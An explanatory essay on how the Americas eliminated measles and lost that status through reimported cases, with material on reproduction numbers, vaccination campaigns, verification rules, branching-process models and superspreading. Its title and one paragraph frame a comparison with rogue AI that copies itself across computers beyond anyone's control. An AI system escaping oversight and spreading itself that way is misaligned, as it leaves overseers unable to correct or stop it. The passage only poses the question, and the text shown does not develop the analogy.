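# How regions cleared of measles lost elimination through reimportation, and what this suggests about clearing rogue AI

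## What it means to eliminate measles from a region

Measles is a viral disease that spreads through the air and causes fever and a rash. It can also cause pneumonia, blindness, brain inflammation and death. Before a vaccine came into use in 1963, nearly every child caught measles and more than 2 million children died of it each year, according to *Canada loses its official 'measles-free' status* (2025) from Gavi, an international alliance that helps poorer countries pay for vaccines. About 100,000 children still die of measles each year, almost all in low-income countries.

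In 2016 the Americas became the first region of the World Health Organization (WHO) to eliminate measles. The region lost that status after outbreaks in Venezuela and Brazil, regained it in 2024 and lost it again in November 2025 because of Canada; a year later Bolivia, Mexico and the United States lost theirs too, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). "Eliminate" is a technical term that means less than it seems to, since a country that has eliminated measles may still see thousands of cases in a bad year.

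### How measles spreads and what immunity does

A person with measles breathes out virus that can stay in the air of a closed space for up to two hours, so a child can catch it in a waiting room after the patient has gone home. Patients are infectious from four days before the appearance of the rash, the most recognisable symptom, until four days after, according to *Chapter 13*, a reference text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Up to nine in ten unprotected people near a patient become infected, according to the City of Eau Claire's public information page *Measles*.

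Measles is easier to eliminate because humans are its only reservoir, according to the CDC, and because recovery brings lifelong immunity, as Science News Explores' *10 things to know about measles* explains. A disease with an animal host can return from the wild after disappearing from people, but measles persists only if infected people keep passing it on before they recover. Each outbreak also leaves fewer people who can catch the virus, and their number grows again mainly through births. US health authorities presume that anyone born before 1957 is protected because nearly everyone that age had measles as a child.

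Vaccination gives most people the same protection without the illness. According to CDC's *Questions About Measles*, one dose is about 93% effective at preventing measles, and two doses are about 97% effective. Some people cannot have the vaccine, including patients whose illness or treatment suppresses the immune system, and it works less well in babies. So even if nobody in a country refused vaccination, some people could still be infected.

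### How much immunity is enough

The basic reproduction number, R0, measures how contagious a disease is. It is the average number of people to whom one infected person passes the disease when nobody else is immune. For measles, it is usually given as 12 to 18. *The basic reproduction number (R0) of measles* (2017) explains that R0 determines how much of a population must be immune before the disease can no longer sustain itself.

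Real populations contain immune people, so a second number, the effective reproduction number (R), matters more from day to day. R is the average number of people whom one case infects, given the immunity and control measures in place. *Documentation of Measles Elimination in Iran* treats R as a gauge of elimination, with a value above 1 meaning that the disease is spreading widely and a value below 1 meaning that the epidemic is declining.

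Suppose R0 is 12 and three-quarters of the population are immune. A typical patient meets as many people as before, but only a quarter of them can catch the virus, so R is 12 × 0.25, or 3, and the outbreak grows. In general, if a share p of the population is immune and people mix at random, then

R = R0 × (1 − p).

The outbreak shrinks when R is below 1, which happens when p is greater than the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0. This threshold is 91.7% for an R0 of 12 and 94.4% for an R0 of 18.

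Health authorities usually set the target at 95% coverage with two doses. This target measures vaccination rather than immunity, so it can't be compared directly with the 94.4% threshold. If two doses protect 97% of those who get them, 95% coverage makes about 92% of the population immune. That is just above the threshold for an R0 of 12 but below the one for 18, which would take coverage of about 97.4%. Immunity from past infection or a single dose has to make up the difference. The 95% figure is therefore best understood as a practical target near the low end of what the conventional R0 range requires. One dose is not enough because, at 93% effectiveness, a one-dose programme would have to reach 98.6% of people if R0 were 12, and could not reach the threshold even with full coverage if R0 were 18.

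The conventional R0 of 12 to 18 is less certain than its constant repetition suggests. Fu, Sbarra and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings*, fitted a transmission model to 172 surveys from 57 countries to estimate the R0 that best explained each survey's results. The surveys measured how many people had measles antibodies, in most cases across several age groups. Only 12.8% of the surveys gave a median estimate between 12 and 18. Three-quarters gave one below 12, and the rest gave one above 18. If R0 were 5 somewhere, 80% immunity would be enough to prevent sustained spread there.

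Relaxing the target on that basis would be rash. The estimates ran from 0.93 to 147, and the bottom of that range cannot be right for a disease that once infected nearly every child. As Fu and colleagues note, the six surveys that put R0 below 1 came from places close to elimination, where the share of people with antibodies was close to the share vaccinated, so the data reveal little about how the virus spreads without vaccination. The estimates also depended on who was tested. Surveys of children alone gave a median of 13.2, while those that included adults gave 5.19. Within single countries, including Brazil and India, estimates spanned a range of 20. A health ministry that planned for the average would leave places with a high R0 underprotected.

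A bigger problem with the formula is that it assumes people mix at random. They mix with their families, schools and congregations, and people who refuse or miss vaccination often live near others who do the same. The result is an immunity gap, which is a community or age group with too few immune people to stop spread, whatever the national average. This is why the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, asks for 95% "across all communities, without exception" in *Reestablishment of Endemic Measles Transmission in the Americas* (2025). In its guidance on judging elimination, published in the *Weekly epidemiological record* (2018), WHO likewise tells reviewers to look below national figures, at districts of 100,000 to 500,000 people.

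### Control, elimination and eradication

A country controls measles when vaccination and other measures keep new infections far below their natural level, though the virus may still circulate continuously. Elimination is the absence of endemic transmission from a defined area, where endemic transmission means that one lineage of the virus spreads without a break for 12 months or more. A lineage is a branch of the virus family tree, which laboratories identify by sequencing. Eradication is the permanent end of the infection worldwide.

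The difference between control and elimination depends on how long transmission lasts rather than on the number of cases. A country could receive forty infected travellers in a year. Epidemiologists call each of these arrivals an importation and the infections that follow import-related. Several of the travellers might start outbreaks that infect a few hundred people in total and each end within three months. The country would still be free of endemic measles, because WHO counts the circulation of an imported lineage for less than 12 months as compatible with elimination. A neighbouring country with only eighty cases would have endemic measles if those cases formed a single chain of transmission that had lasted thirteen months.

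In the first 28 weeks of 2026, PAHO (2026) counted 28,543 measles cases in Guatemala and 82 in Bolivia, but only Bolivia lost its elimination status that November. Guatemala's outbreak had probably not yet lasted a year, which is how long measles must keep spreading before a country loses the status. When PAHO's Director listed the countries with active outbreaks in November 2025, Bolivia was among them and Guatemala was not. *Sustaining measles and rubella elimination through the Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission*, by Andrus, Santos and colleagues, describes an earlier outbreak that began in New York and took nearly a year of intense effort to stop. The United States came close to losing its status but kept it.

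Eradication differs from elimination in that it lets countries safely stop vaccinating. After smallpox was eradicated, governments could end routine vaccination because there was no virus left to import. The Americas had no endemic measles in 2016 but still had to vaccinate, since any flight from a region with measles might carry an infected passenger. A panel that WHO convened in 2010 concluded that measles can and should be eradicated. That remains a long way off, as the 2023 counts of countries in each of WHO's official categories show. The counts are from *Summary of measles elimination status, by World Health Organization Region*.

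| Category | What the evidence must show | Countries in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Endemic | A chain of 12 months or more, in a country that never had verified elimination | 85 |
| Eliminated | No endemic transmission for at least 12 months | 21 |
| Verified | No endemic transmission for at least 36 months, with confirmation from a regional commission | 82 |
| Re-established | A chain of 12 months or more, in a country that once had verified elimination | 5 |

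One other country sent no report. The middle two categories also require good surveillance, because without it measles could spread undetected.

### Who decides, and how a country regains its status

In the Americas, PAHO's Director makes the decision on the advice of an independent commission of public health experts. Every country sends the commission an annual report. Where there has been an outbreak, the commission also examines case investigations, laboratory results and the genetic sequences of the virus to determine whether the same genotype and lineage has spread continuously for 12 months or more. It then makes a recommendation, and the Director announces the outcome.

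The 12 months must belong to one chain, so a year of separate outbreaks does not count, however bad they are. *Canada loses measles elimination status after record year of outbreaks* (2025), published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, originally suggested that the United States might lose its status in January 2026. CIDRAP later issued a correction explaining that this would happen only if a single outbreak lasted the full year.

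Reviewers have to piece together evidence to tell one long chain of transmission from several short ones. Genotypes, the broad families of measles virus, used to help a good deal, but WHO warns that so little diversity remains among them that reviewers now need to compare lineages, which are finer subdivisions. If two outbreaks have different lineages, neither caused the other. A match is weaker evidence, because two travellers can bring home the same lineage from the same foreign outbreak several months apart. Whole-genome sequencing can sometimes separate such cases, but it takes time. PAHO's *Update on the review of measles elimination status* (2026) gives the US authorities' sequencing work as one reason for holding the US review in November 2026, although the year under review began on 20 January 2025. Under the rules in PAHO's *Measles and Rubella Elimination Regional Monitoring and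 Re-Verification Commission*, rescheduling the meeting does not change the period that the commission assesses.

Losing elimination status carries no formal penalty. To regain it, a country must interrupt endemic transmission for at least 12 months, give PAHO a plan for correcting what went wrong, and show that it has strengthened vaccination, surveillance and its response to outbreaks. WHO's global guidance allows reviewers to require 12 to 36 months without endemic transmission, depending on how convincing the corrections are. In practice, 12 months has been a minimum. Brazil had its last endemic case in June 2022 and regained its status in November 2024, and Venezuela went about four years without endemic transmission before the commission cleared it.

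The rule for a whole region is stricter, since every country in it must be free of endemic transmission at once. A region counts as a single area, so a chain of transmission that lasts a year in one part of it has lasted a year in the region. When Canada lost its status in 2025, the Americas lost theirs too, although the other 34 countries kept their own. In 2023, the region had no status because Brazil had not yet regained its own, even though the other 34 countries had verified elimination. The rule reflects how measles spreads. WHO notes that as long as measles is endemic in even one country, all the others remain at risk of outbreaks from imported cases, and a neighbour with heavy cross-border traffic is a likely source.

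A similar question arises about rogue AI, meaning an AI system that runs and acts outside anyone's control. Suppose such a system can copy itself from computer to computer. A group of cooperating countries shuts down all the running copies it can find on its own territory, but copies keep running in countries that cannot or will not remove them. Could the group stay clear for as long as a network connects it to those countries, and does the experience of measles help answer that?

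## How the Americas eliminated measles and how long it lasted

Countries in the Americas reported about 250,000 cases of measles in 1990 and little more than 100 in 2003, according to CDC's *Progress Toward Measles Elimination*. Most countries were already vaccinating infants by the late 1980s. The decline came mostly from mass campaigns that also vaccinated older children, supported by a surveillance system meant to find every remaining case.

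### The 1994 goal and the vaccination campaigns

Before vaccination, measles epidemics returned every few years. Routine vaccination lengthened the gaps to as much as 9 years in Chile and 12 in the United States, but the epidemics still came back. In *Can measles be eradicated globally?*, Ciro de Quadros attributes this to the number of unprotected children, which slowly grows every year even under a good programme because some children miss their dose and the vaccine fails in a few who get it.

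Cuba was the first country to deal with the build-up through mass vaccination, and it stopped transmission in the late 1980s. The English-speaking Caribbean followed in May 1991 with a campaign for children aged nine months to 14 years, and its governments told PAHO (2016) that they had seen no endemic case since. Other Latin American countries began similar campaigns in 1992. In September 1994 the region's health ministers set a goal of eliminating measles by 2000 (PAHO, *Bye bye, measles and rubella!*, 2016).

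PAHO's strategy began with a one-time catch-up campaign in each country. It offered the vaccine to every child aged 1 to 14, including those who had already had a dose, because more than 90% of cases were in that age group. Countries held the campaign in the low season for measles, hoping to break all remaining chains of transmission at once.

Keep-up was the routine vaccination of each new group of one-year-olds, with a target of 95% in every district. Countries had previously vaccinated at nine months. Once the catch-up campaign had made measles rare, they could wait until the first birthday, when the vaccine works better (Le, Mhaskar and colleagues, *Reemergence of Measles in the Americas*, 2017).

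Follow-up campaigns came about every four years and offered a dose to all children aged 1 to 4, whatever their vaccination history. They reached children whom the routine service had missed and gave a second chance to those whose first dose had failed. The interval was based on an estimate of how fast unprotected children accumulate. At 80% coverage, a fifth of each year's children go unvaccinated, so after five years their number equals one year's births. If one dose is 93% effective, counting vaccine failures shortens that to just under four years. At 95% coverage with the same vaccine, it would take more than eight years. Better routine vaccination therefore allows longer gaps between campaigns, but one routine dose can never replace them. PAHO's advisers let a country stop the campaigns only if it could guarantee more than 95% coverage with each of two routine doses in every municipality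 (PAHO, *TAG Recommendations for Measles*, 2024). Districts that fell short of 95% were supposed to hold mop-up campaigns, often from door to door.

São Paulo was the only Brazilian state that skipped the follow-up campaign due in 1996. Early the next year, a virus that probably came from Europe started an outbreak there. Brazil reported 52,284 cases in 1997, compared with 2,109 in the whole region in 1996, according to CDC's *Progress Toward Interrupting Indigenous Measles Transmission*. The virus spread to Argentina, Bolivia, the Dominican Republic and Haiti. De Quadros sees the episode as support for the full strategy, since importations into countries that followed it caused few further cases. He had directed PAHO's vaccine division, so he was judging his own programme. The skipped campaign probably explains much of the outbreak but not all of it, because the city was also crowded, routine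 coverage was low, and many young adults had neither caught measles nor been vaccinated.

The strategy had focused on children and missed those young adults. In 1999 PAHO's advisers suggested that countries facing an outbreak consider quickly vaccinating teachers, university students, soldiers and people in prisons, factories and work camps. The effort to eliminate rubella, a milder disease that can severely harm a fetus, did more to fix the problem. Between 1998 and 2008, countries vaccinated about 250 million people in "speed-up" campaigns that gave adolescents and adults a combined measles and rubella vaccine.

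### Finding cases and paying for vaccine

Under PAHO's system, any health worker who suspected measles had to report it. An epidemiologist then visited the patient, ideally within 48 hours, and took blood, which a laboratory tested for antibodies that indicate recent infection. Countries sent data to PAHO every week. A regional laboratory network started in 1995 and had 138 members by 2011 (Rey-Benito, Pastor and colleagues, *Sustaining the Elimination of Measles, Rubella and Congenital Rubella Syndrome*, 2024).

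As measles disappeared, nearly all suspected cases turned out to be something else, which was evidence that transmission had stopped. Health workers also searched for cases. After two travellers brought measles to El Salvador from Europe in 2001, searchers visited virtually every household in the country and found no further cases. The Dominican Republic and Haiti offered health workers US$100 for finding a case of measles or polio during house-to-house vaccination against both diseases, and nobody found one.

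Governments paid for much of this themselves. Paraguay's parliament, for example, raised the national vaccination budget from $600,000 to $3 million after lobbying that began in 1999. Governments also kept vaccine prices down by buying together through the Revolving Fund, which PAHO set up in 1979. In 2016 a dose of combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine cost Latin American countries $1.14 through the fund.

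Vaccination Week in the Americas, an annual regional drive, grew out of a 2002 measles outbreak on the border between Venezuela and Colombia. Health ministers from the Andean countries agreed to vaccinate at the same time, and 19 countries and territories joined the first week in June 2003. The drive has since reached more than 1.15 billion people, according to Ropero, Kurtis and colleagues (2024), in *Vaccination Week in the Americas*. That total covers all vaccines, and it is unclear how many people would have been vaccinated anyway, since some countries used the week for campaigns they already needed. Coordination was a clearer benefit. In 2008 Honduras, Guatemala, Nicaragua and Panama ran their follow-up campaigns together, so that families moving across a border were less likely to miss both countries' campaigns.

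### The last endemic outbreak

Annual cases fell from about 250,000 in 1990 to 1,755 in 2000, according to PAHO's *Towards measles eradication in the Americas* (2002). The region narrowly missed its deadline. Transmission of the D6 genotype, which had caused large outbreaks since 1995, ended in September 2001.

By then another genotype, D9, had reached Venezuela from Europe. It spread to 16 of the country's 24 states, causing 2,397 cases there in 2002 and another 139 in Colombia. The last patient fell ill on 16 November 2002. The outbreak lasted 14 months according to PAHO and 16 according to CDC. Both figures exceed the 12-month threshold for endemic transmission, so the region's last endemic virus before elimination was an imported one.

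### Why verification took until 2016

In 2002 the region had no agreed way of proving that measles was gone. A panel of experts drew up common definitions in 2004, but PAHO's members did not resolve to set up national commissions to document elimination until 2007. An international expert committee followed in 2010. It examined measles and rubella together, and endemic rubella had persisted until 2009. It took six years to assemble the vaccination records, laboratory results and virus sequences needed to document the required three years without an endemic case.

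The committee was nearly ready to decide in April 2014, but it waited because of an outbreak in Brazil that had begun in March 2013 in the north-eastern states of Pernambuco and Ceará. Infants under one, most of them too young for routine vaccination, made up 42% of the first 379 cases, according to PAHO's *Plan of Action for Maintaining Measles, Rubella, and Congenital Rubella Syndrome Elimination* (2014). The outbreak was still going in 2015, when PAHO's advisers called on Brazil to take "decisive measures" to end it. Brazil recorded the outbreak's last case in July 2015, and the committee declared the Americas free of endemic measles on 27 September 2016.

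This outbreak complicates the claim that the region had been clear since 2002. In April 2015 the committee found that endemic transmission had emerged in Brazil, according to *Expert committee declares WHO Region of the Americas measles-free* (2016). Yet PAHO's *Region of the Americas is declared free of measles* (2016) reports more than 12 years of sustained elimination in the region. That can't be right under the 12-month definition. The declaration came 14 months after Brazil's last case, so the committee cannot have counted its three years from the end of that outbreak. If it had, it could not have declared elimination until July 2018, a year after measles had begun spreading again in Venezuela.

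The Americas kept measles eliminated for almost 15 years, from November 2002 to July 2017, apart from one lapse, which Brazil ended. The region's official elimination status lasted less than two years.

### Fifteen years of imported cases

Measles remained common elsewhere throughout this period. Countries worldwide reported 278,417 cases in 2008, then the lowest total on record, according to CDC. The Americas had 207 of them, fewer than one in a thousand. The yearly counts below up to 2010 come from PAHO's *Measles / Rubella Surveillance* (2011). Those for later years come from later PAHO reports, including *Recent measles outbreaks point to gaps in elimination efforts in the Americas* and *Measles/Rubella Surveillance Bulletin* (2016).

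| Year | Confirmed cases | Year | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 119 | 2010 | 253 |
| 2004 | 108 | 2011 | 1,369 |
| 2005 | 85 | 2012 | 143 |
| 2006 | 226 | 2013 | 473 |
| 2007 | 176 | 2014 | 1,848 |
| 2008 | 207 | 2015 | 613 |
| 2009 | 89 | 2016 | 65 (to 24 September) |

PAHO uses the term "imported" loosely for the cases from 2003 to 2014. It includes import-related cases, and investigators could not always find the traveller who had started a chain of infection. Of 42 cases in the United States in 2003, nine had no known source.

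The virus arrived from many places. In 2003 a man brought it to Chile from Japan, another brought it to Costa Rica from India, and a third returned to Brazil from Europe and infected an 11-month-old baby. None of these cases led to a large outbreak. But Mexico had 44 cases that year, in three chains of transmission of a genotype known from eastern Asia, and vaccinated about 10 million children in response. Between 2009 and 2013 laboratories in the region identified ten genotypes, so the virus must have been imported at least ten times in those years, and almost certainly many more.

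Cases in the Americas also rose when measles surged elsewhere. In 2011, during large outbreaks in Europe and Africa, the region had almost nine times as many cases as its previous yearly average. Canada, Ecuador and the United States accounted for 93% of them, according to PAHO's *Elimination of measles and rubella in the Americas*. In 2015 nearly all the cases were in Brazil, Canada and the United States, where an outbreak had begun at Disneyland in California the previous December. The worldwide total fell from 853,480 cases in 2000 to 244,704 in 2015. The region stayed clear despite constant importation, but for most of the period the risk of importation was falling.

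Ecuador's outbreak of 2011 and 2012 showed that a country with high average vaccination coverage can still have poorly vaccinated groups. The country had reported 100% coverage in 2007 and no home-grown cases since 1996, according to PAHO's *Immunization Newsletter* (2010). Le and colleagues analysed health ministry records of 333 cases, 17 confirmed by laboratories and the rest linked by investigators to a confirmed patient. Indigenous people made up 68% of the cases, and 74% of all patients had never had a dose. Almost half of the patients lived in one province, Tungurahua. Le and colleagues suggest that many Indigenous mothers had no immunity to pass on to their babies, which would help explain why a third of the patients were under one. The virus belonged to a genotype that circulates mainly in Africa, though it may have arrived through Spain, where many Ecuadoreans had gone to work.

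### Vaccination coverage before 2017

Reported first-dose coverage in the region was 94% in 2000, 96% in 2001 and 92% in 2002. CDC noted that better calculation methods might explain the dip. Coverage was 94% again in 2012. Within the region, coverage in 2002 ranged from 51% in one Latin American and Caribbean subregion to 99% across Argentina, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay. Twelve countries reported less than 90%. Outside the United States and Canada, which did not collect the figure, only half of children lived in municipalities with coverage of at least 95%.

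Second-dose coverage was lower still, at 77% in 2012. Bolivia, the Dominican Republic, Guatemala, Haiti and Honduras had no routine second dose and relied on follow-up campaigns to provide one. PAHO's advisers had already singled out Guatemala and Haiti in 1999 for their large numbers of unprotected children, and Haiti had more than 1,000 cases in 2000 and 2001.

On these figures, routine vaccination alone would not have been enough. At those coverage rates, about 90.5% of children would have been immune, assuming everyone who had a second dose in 2012 had also had a first. That is slightly below the 91.7% threshold for an R0 of 12, even before allowing for the clustering of unvaccinated children. Vaccination campaigns made up much of the shortfall, reaching nearly 500 million people between 1994 and 2013. By 2014, every Latin American country had held at least one follow-up campaign within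 the previous five years. Past infection protected many older adults.

Elimination therefore lasted in a region that kept first-dose coverage above 90% in the years for which PAHO and CDC give averages, and that repeatedly vaccinated the children its clinics had missed. There was little room for coverage to fall. Ropero and colleagues report that it ranged from 85% to 91% between 2017 and 2022, and the earlier record gives no reason to expect elimination to last at that level.

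## Why imported cases usually die out and sometimes do not

Travellers brought measles into the United States at least 747 times between 2001 and 2019, but no lineage of the virus spread there for 12 months. Most importations led to few further cases or none. *Maintenance of Measles Elimination Status in the United States for 20 Years* (Mathis, Clemmons and colleagues, 2022) sorts the country's 3,873 cases into 872 clusters of linked infections, 602 of which had only one patient. But seven outbreaks accounted for almost half of all cases.

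### How a chain of infection ends

A branching process is a model in which each case infects a random number of people, each of them infects a random number in turn, and the chain ends when a whole generation infects nobody. If R, the average number of people each case infects, stays the same throughout, an imported case leads on average to R cases in the first generation, R² in the second and R³ in the third. When R is below 1 these numbers shrink, and the average size of the whole chain, including the traveller who started it, is

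1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

An importation therefore leads to 2 cases on average at R = 0.5, 5 at R = 0.8 and 20 at R = 0.95. The average climbs steeply as R nears 1, even though every chain still ends. The United States had 123 importations and 253 cases between 2001 and 2004, or about two cases per importation. Between 2017 and 2019 it had 194 importations and 1,775 cases, or about nine per importation. Importations per year roughly doubled between the two periods, while cases per year rose ninefold.

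De Serres, Gay and Farrington (2000), in *Epidemiology of transmissible diseases after elimination*, used this model to define elimination as a situation in which sustained transmission cannot occur and any spread from importations ends without intervention. They did not require a total absence of cases, because that would require everyone to be immune, which they considered costly and unrealistic. In a follow-up, *Assessment of the Status of Measles Elimination from Reported Outbreaks*, Gay, De Serres and colleagues (2004) stated that keeping R below 1 is necessary and sufficient for elimination.

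Under the official rule, however, a country loses its elimination status if a chain of transmission lasts 12 months, which can happen even when R is just below 1. A generation of measles takes about 11 days, so 12 months is about 33 generations. Suppose the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events. An importation then has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of starting a chain that lasts a year if R is 0.8, but about a 1 in 50 chance if R is 0.95. At 60 importations a year, close to the US rate in 2017–2019, a country with an R of 0.95 would have about one such chain start every year. It would lose its elimination status even though each chain eventually died out, so a country needs an R well below 1 to be safe.

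### Estimating R from the share of imported cases

Health authorities can rarely observe who infected whom, but they can often tell which patients caught measles abroad. If each importation leads to 1/(1 − R) cases, then imported cases make up a share P = 1 − R of the total, so

R = 1 − P.

Imported cases were 19% of the US total between 2001 and 2019, which gives an R of 0.81. Mathis and colleagues got similar estimates from two other methods, 0.78 from cluster sizes and 0.74 from the dates on which patients developed a rash. The methods agreed less closely in *Assessment of the status of measles elimination in the United States, 2001-2014* (Gastañaduy, Paul and colleagues, 2017), which applied several to the same outbreaks and got 0.72 from the imported share, 0.66 from cluster sizes and 0.45 from the number of generations. These estimates span about three times the width of any one confidence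 interval, so small differences in R between countries or periods mean little.

In *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak* (2015), Blumberg, Worden and colleagues investigated whether the Disneyland outbreak showed that R had risen above an earlier estimate of 0.52 for 2001 to 2011. Forty Californians caught measles at the park in December 2014, and 91 more cases followed in the state. Choosing to study an outbreak because it is large tends to lead to overestimates of R, so they set aside the spread inside the park and treated the 40 as if they were importations. That gives an R of 0.69 (1 − 40/131), with a confidence interval of 0.48 to 1.04, so the outbreak is compatible both with no change since 2011 and with an R slightly above 1. When they let R vary during the outbreak, they estimated 1.20 for the people infected at the park and 0.47 for everyone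 after them. Public warnings may explain the fall, but it could also be chance.

In Iran, 157 of 759 cases between 2014 and 2016 were imported, all but one from Afghanistan. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* (Piri, Karami and colleagues, 2019) estimated R at 0.79 from the imported share and 0.83 from outbreak sizes. Its third estimate, 0.76 from the number of generations, is hard to trust because the same method gave only 0.55, 0.55 and 0.30 for the individual years.

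| Setting | R (95% confidence interval) | Average cases per importation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2001–2011 | 0.52 (0.44–0.60) | 2.1 | Blumberg and colleagues |
| United States, 2001–2014, from cluster sizes | 0.66 (0.62–0.70) | 2.9 | Gastañaduy and colleagues |
| United States, 2001–2019, from cluster sizes | 0.78 (0.72–0.83) | 4.5 | Mathis and colleagues |
| Disneyland outbreak, after the park | 0.69 (0.48–1.04) | 3.2 | Blumberg and colleagues |
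| Iran, 2014–2016, from imported share | 0.79 (0.73–0.86) | 4.8 | Piri and colleagues |
| Iran, 2014–2016, from outbreak sizes | 0.83 (0.68–0.97) | 5.9 | Piri and colleagues |

A serious weakness of the formula R = 1 − P is that it can never give a value above 1. It assumes that every local case descends from a recorded importation and that every chain has ended. *Documentation of Measles Elimination in Iran* used it to calculate an R of 0.87 for 2012, although the same paper classified 65 of that year's 186 outbreak cases as endemic in origin.

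A falling imported share is a good warning sign, but it cannot show whether R has passed 1. About 40% of US cases were imported between 2001 and 2011, compared with 10% in 2025 and 6% in early 2026, according to the CIDRAP opinion article *Call it what it is*. Developments Today's *Measles’ return is testing a public-health milestone* gives 6% to 7% for the whole period since the start of 2025. Subtracting these recent shares from 1 gives an R between 0.90 and 0.94, which would suggest that measles is still under control. But a letter in *The Lancet*, which estimated R day by day from case counts, found it above 1 on 285 of 376 days, according to CIDRAP's *US ‘highly likely’ to lose measles elimination status this fall, analysis warns* (2026).

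A more direct test would be to stop all importation and see whether the disease persists. *How absolute is zero?*, a paper on malaria, defines endemic transmission this way, as infection that would continue without importation. The COVID-19 pandemic came close to providing this test for measles. While governments restricted travel, the United States reported only 15 measles cases between January 2020 and August 2021. Distancing and school closures must also have reduced R, so the test was imperfect, but an established chain of transmission would probably have produced more cases.

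### Superspreading

A Poisson distribution assumes that all patients are equally likely to infect others, so any difference in how many people they infect is due to chance. Real patients vary much more than this, since one may stay at home with immune relatives while another sits in a hospital waiting room. Epidemiologists often describe this variation with a negative binomial distribution, which has the same average, R, and a second parameter, k, that measures how evenly infections are spread across patients. The variance is R + R²/k, so when k is small, a few patients cause most of the infections.

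For measles in the United States, k is about 0.28. With an R of 0.78, the negative binomial model predicts that 69% of patients infect nobody, while the Poisson model predicts 46%. In the observed data, 69% of clusters had only one case. The comparison shows how badly the Poisson model fits, but it is not an independent test of the negative binomial model, because Mathis and colleagues chose R and k to fit these clusters.

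*Factors Associated With Measles Transmission in the United States* (Gastañaduy, Funk and colleagues, 2019) identified 23 people among 2,218 cases, about 1%, who had each infected an estimated five or more others. The median estimate for this group was 6.1 infections per person, and the highest was 18.1. Nineteen of the 23 were unvaccinated, and the vaccination status of the other four was unknown. Most of these superspreading events happened early in an outbreak, in places such as hospitals, homes and schools.

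With superspreading, the average chain still has 1/(1 − R) cases, but more imported cases infect no one else, and a few lead to outbreaks much larger than the average. Chains that last a very long time also become rarer. At an R of 0.95 and a k of 0.27, about 1 importation in 200 would start a chain lasting a year, compared with 1 in 50 under the Poisson model.

The risk of a large outbreak depends heavily on R, even when R is well below 1. The Disneyland outbreak reached 147 cases in the United States. Blumberg and colleagues calculated that, with 60 importations a year, an R of 0.52 and a k of 0.27, an outbreak at least that large should happen about once in 14,200 years. With the later estimates, an R of 0.78 and a k of 0.28, the same formula gives about once in six years. This is much closer to what happened, since the seven largest US outbreaks between 2001 and 2019 had a median size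 of 147 cases, which means at least four were that large. Blumberg and colleagues had warned that 2001 to 2011 were quiet years and that data from them might be of little use for estimating the risk of rare, large outbreaks.

### What happens when R is above 1

Even when R is above 1, a single importation may come to nothing, because the traveller may happen to infect nobody, or the first few patients may. Let q be the probability that a chain starting from one case dies out. If that case infects n people, the chain ends only if all n of their chains end, which has probability qⁿ. Averaging over the Poisson distribution gives

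q = e^(−R(1 − q)).

If each case infects R others on average, the probability q that a chain of infection dies out is 1 when R is 1 or less. When R is 1.5, q is 0.42, so about two in five importations would still die out. The rest would grow into large outbreaks unless something changed.

At an R of 1.5, a single importation has a 0.42 probability of dying out. If importations are independent, the probability that ten in a row all die out is 0.42^10, or about 0.0002. A country with that R and many foreign visitors is therefore very unlikely to avoid a large outbreak for long.

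Superspreading delays the outbreak but does not prevent it. At an R of 1.5 and a k of 0.27, a single importation dies out with probability 0.85, but the probability that all of them die out falls to 0.19 for ten importations and about 1 in 20,000 for sixty. A small country that receives only five importations a year would have a 44% chance of getting through the year without a large outbreak, even though its R was far above the threshold. Several quiet years in such a country are therefore weak evidence that immunity is high enough.

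Border controls reduce the number of importations but do not change q, which depends on what happens after a traveller arrives. Suppose controls stopped nine out of ten infected travellers, so a country with an R of 1.5 received six importations a year instead of sixty. With k again at 0.27, the chance of a large outbreak would be 63% in the first year and 95% within three years.

Stopping nine out of ten would also be difficult. The rash usually appears one to three weeks after exposure, and for much of that time the traveller has no symptoms that screening could detect. Arino, Djuikem and Hurford (2026), in *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures*, modelled this problem with COVID-19 in mind. In their model, screening travellers before departure could not prevent outbreaks in a destination where R was above 1, because people in the early stage of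 infection crossed the border undetected. Quarantine after arrival and travel bans worked better, but only if strict and early. Governments that waited for the first local case nearly always acted too late. Some isolated places did keep COVID-19 out for a long time. Nunavut, in northern Canada, made travellers quarantine for two weeks before they flew in and had no cases for the first nine months of the pandemic. Few countries could keep up such a quarantine for as long as measles survives elsewhere.

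### Why the national average can mislead

So far R has been a single number for a whole country. Take an R0 of 12 and a vaccine that protects 97% of the people who receive it. At 95% coverage,

R = 12 × (1 − 0.97 × 0.95) = 0.94,

and imported measles dies out. In a community with 60% coverage whose members mix mainly with each other,

R = 12 × (1 − 0.97 × 0.60) = 5.0.

Both can be true in the same country. If that community makes up 2% of the population, coverage of 95.7% everywhere else brings the national average back to 95%. The R for an imported case is 0.86 in the rest of the country and 5.0 in the community. In a community of 10,000 people, about 4,180 could catch measles, and an unchecked outbreak would infect nearly all of them. Many of those infected would have contact with outsiders, so one importation into the community could lead to dozens of new introductions elsewhere.

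The US data show this kind of clustering. Five of the seven largest outbreaks up to 2019 were in close-knit communities already known to have low vaccination rates. Gastañaduy and colleagues found that unvaccinated patients infected an average of 0.61 unvaccinated people and 0.06 vaccinated people, a ratio of about ten to one. The vaccine's protection explains only part of that difference. If 90% of people had been vaccinated, the vaccine protected 97% of them and everyone mixed at random, the ratio would be less than four to one. Unvaccinated people must also have met each other more often than they would by chance, although gaps in vaccination records make the size of this effect uncertain.

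Imported cases were also slightly less infectious than local ones, with an R of 0.56 compared with 0.67. Gastañaduy and colleagues suggest this is because foreign visitors leave quickly and rarely meet the communities most at risk. A chain that reaches a second or third generation is more likely to be in such a community, so early growth in an outbreak suggests that more cases will follow. The negative binomial model doesn't capture this because it draws each patient's infectiousness independently. In an immunity gap, everyone in the chain has a high R because the people around them lack immunity.

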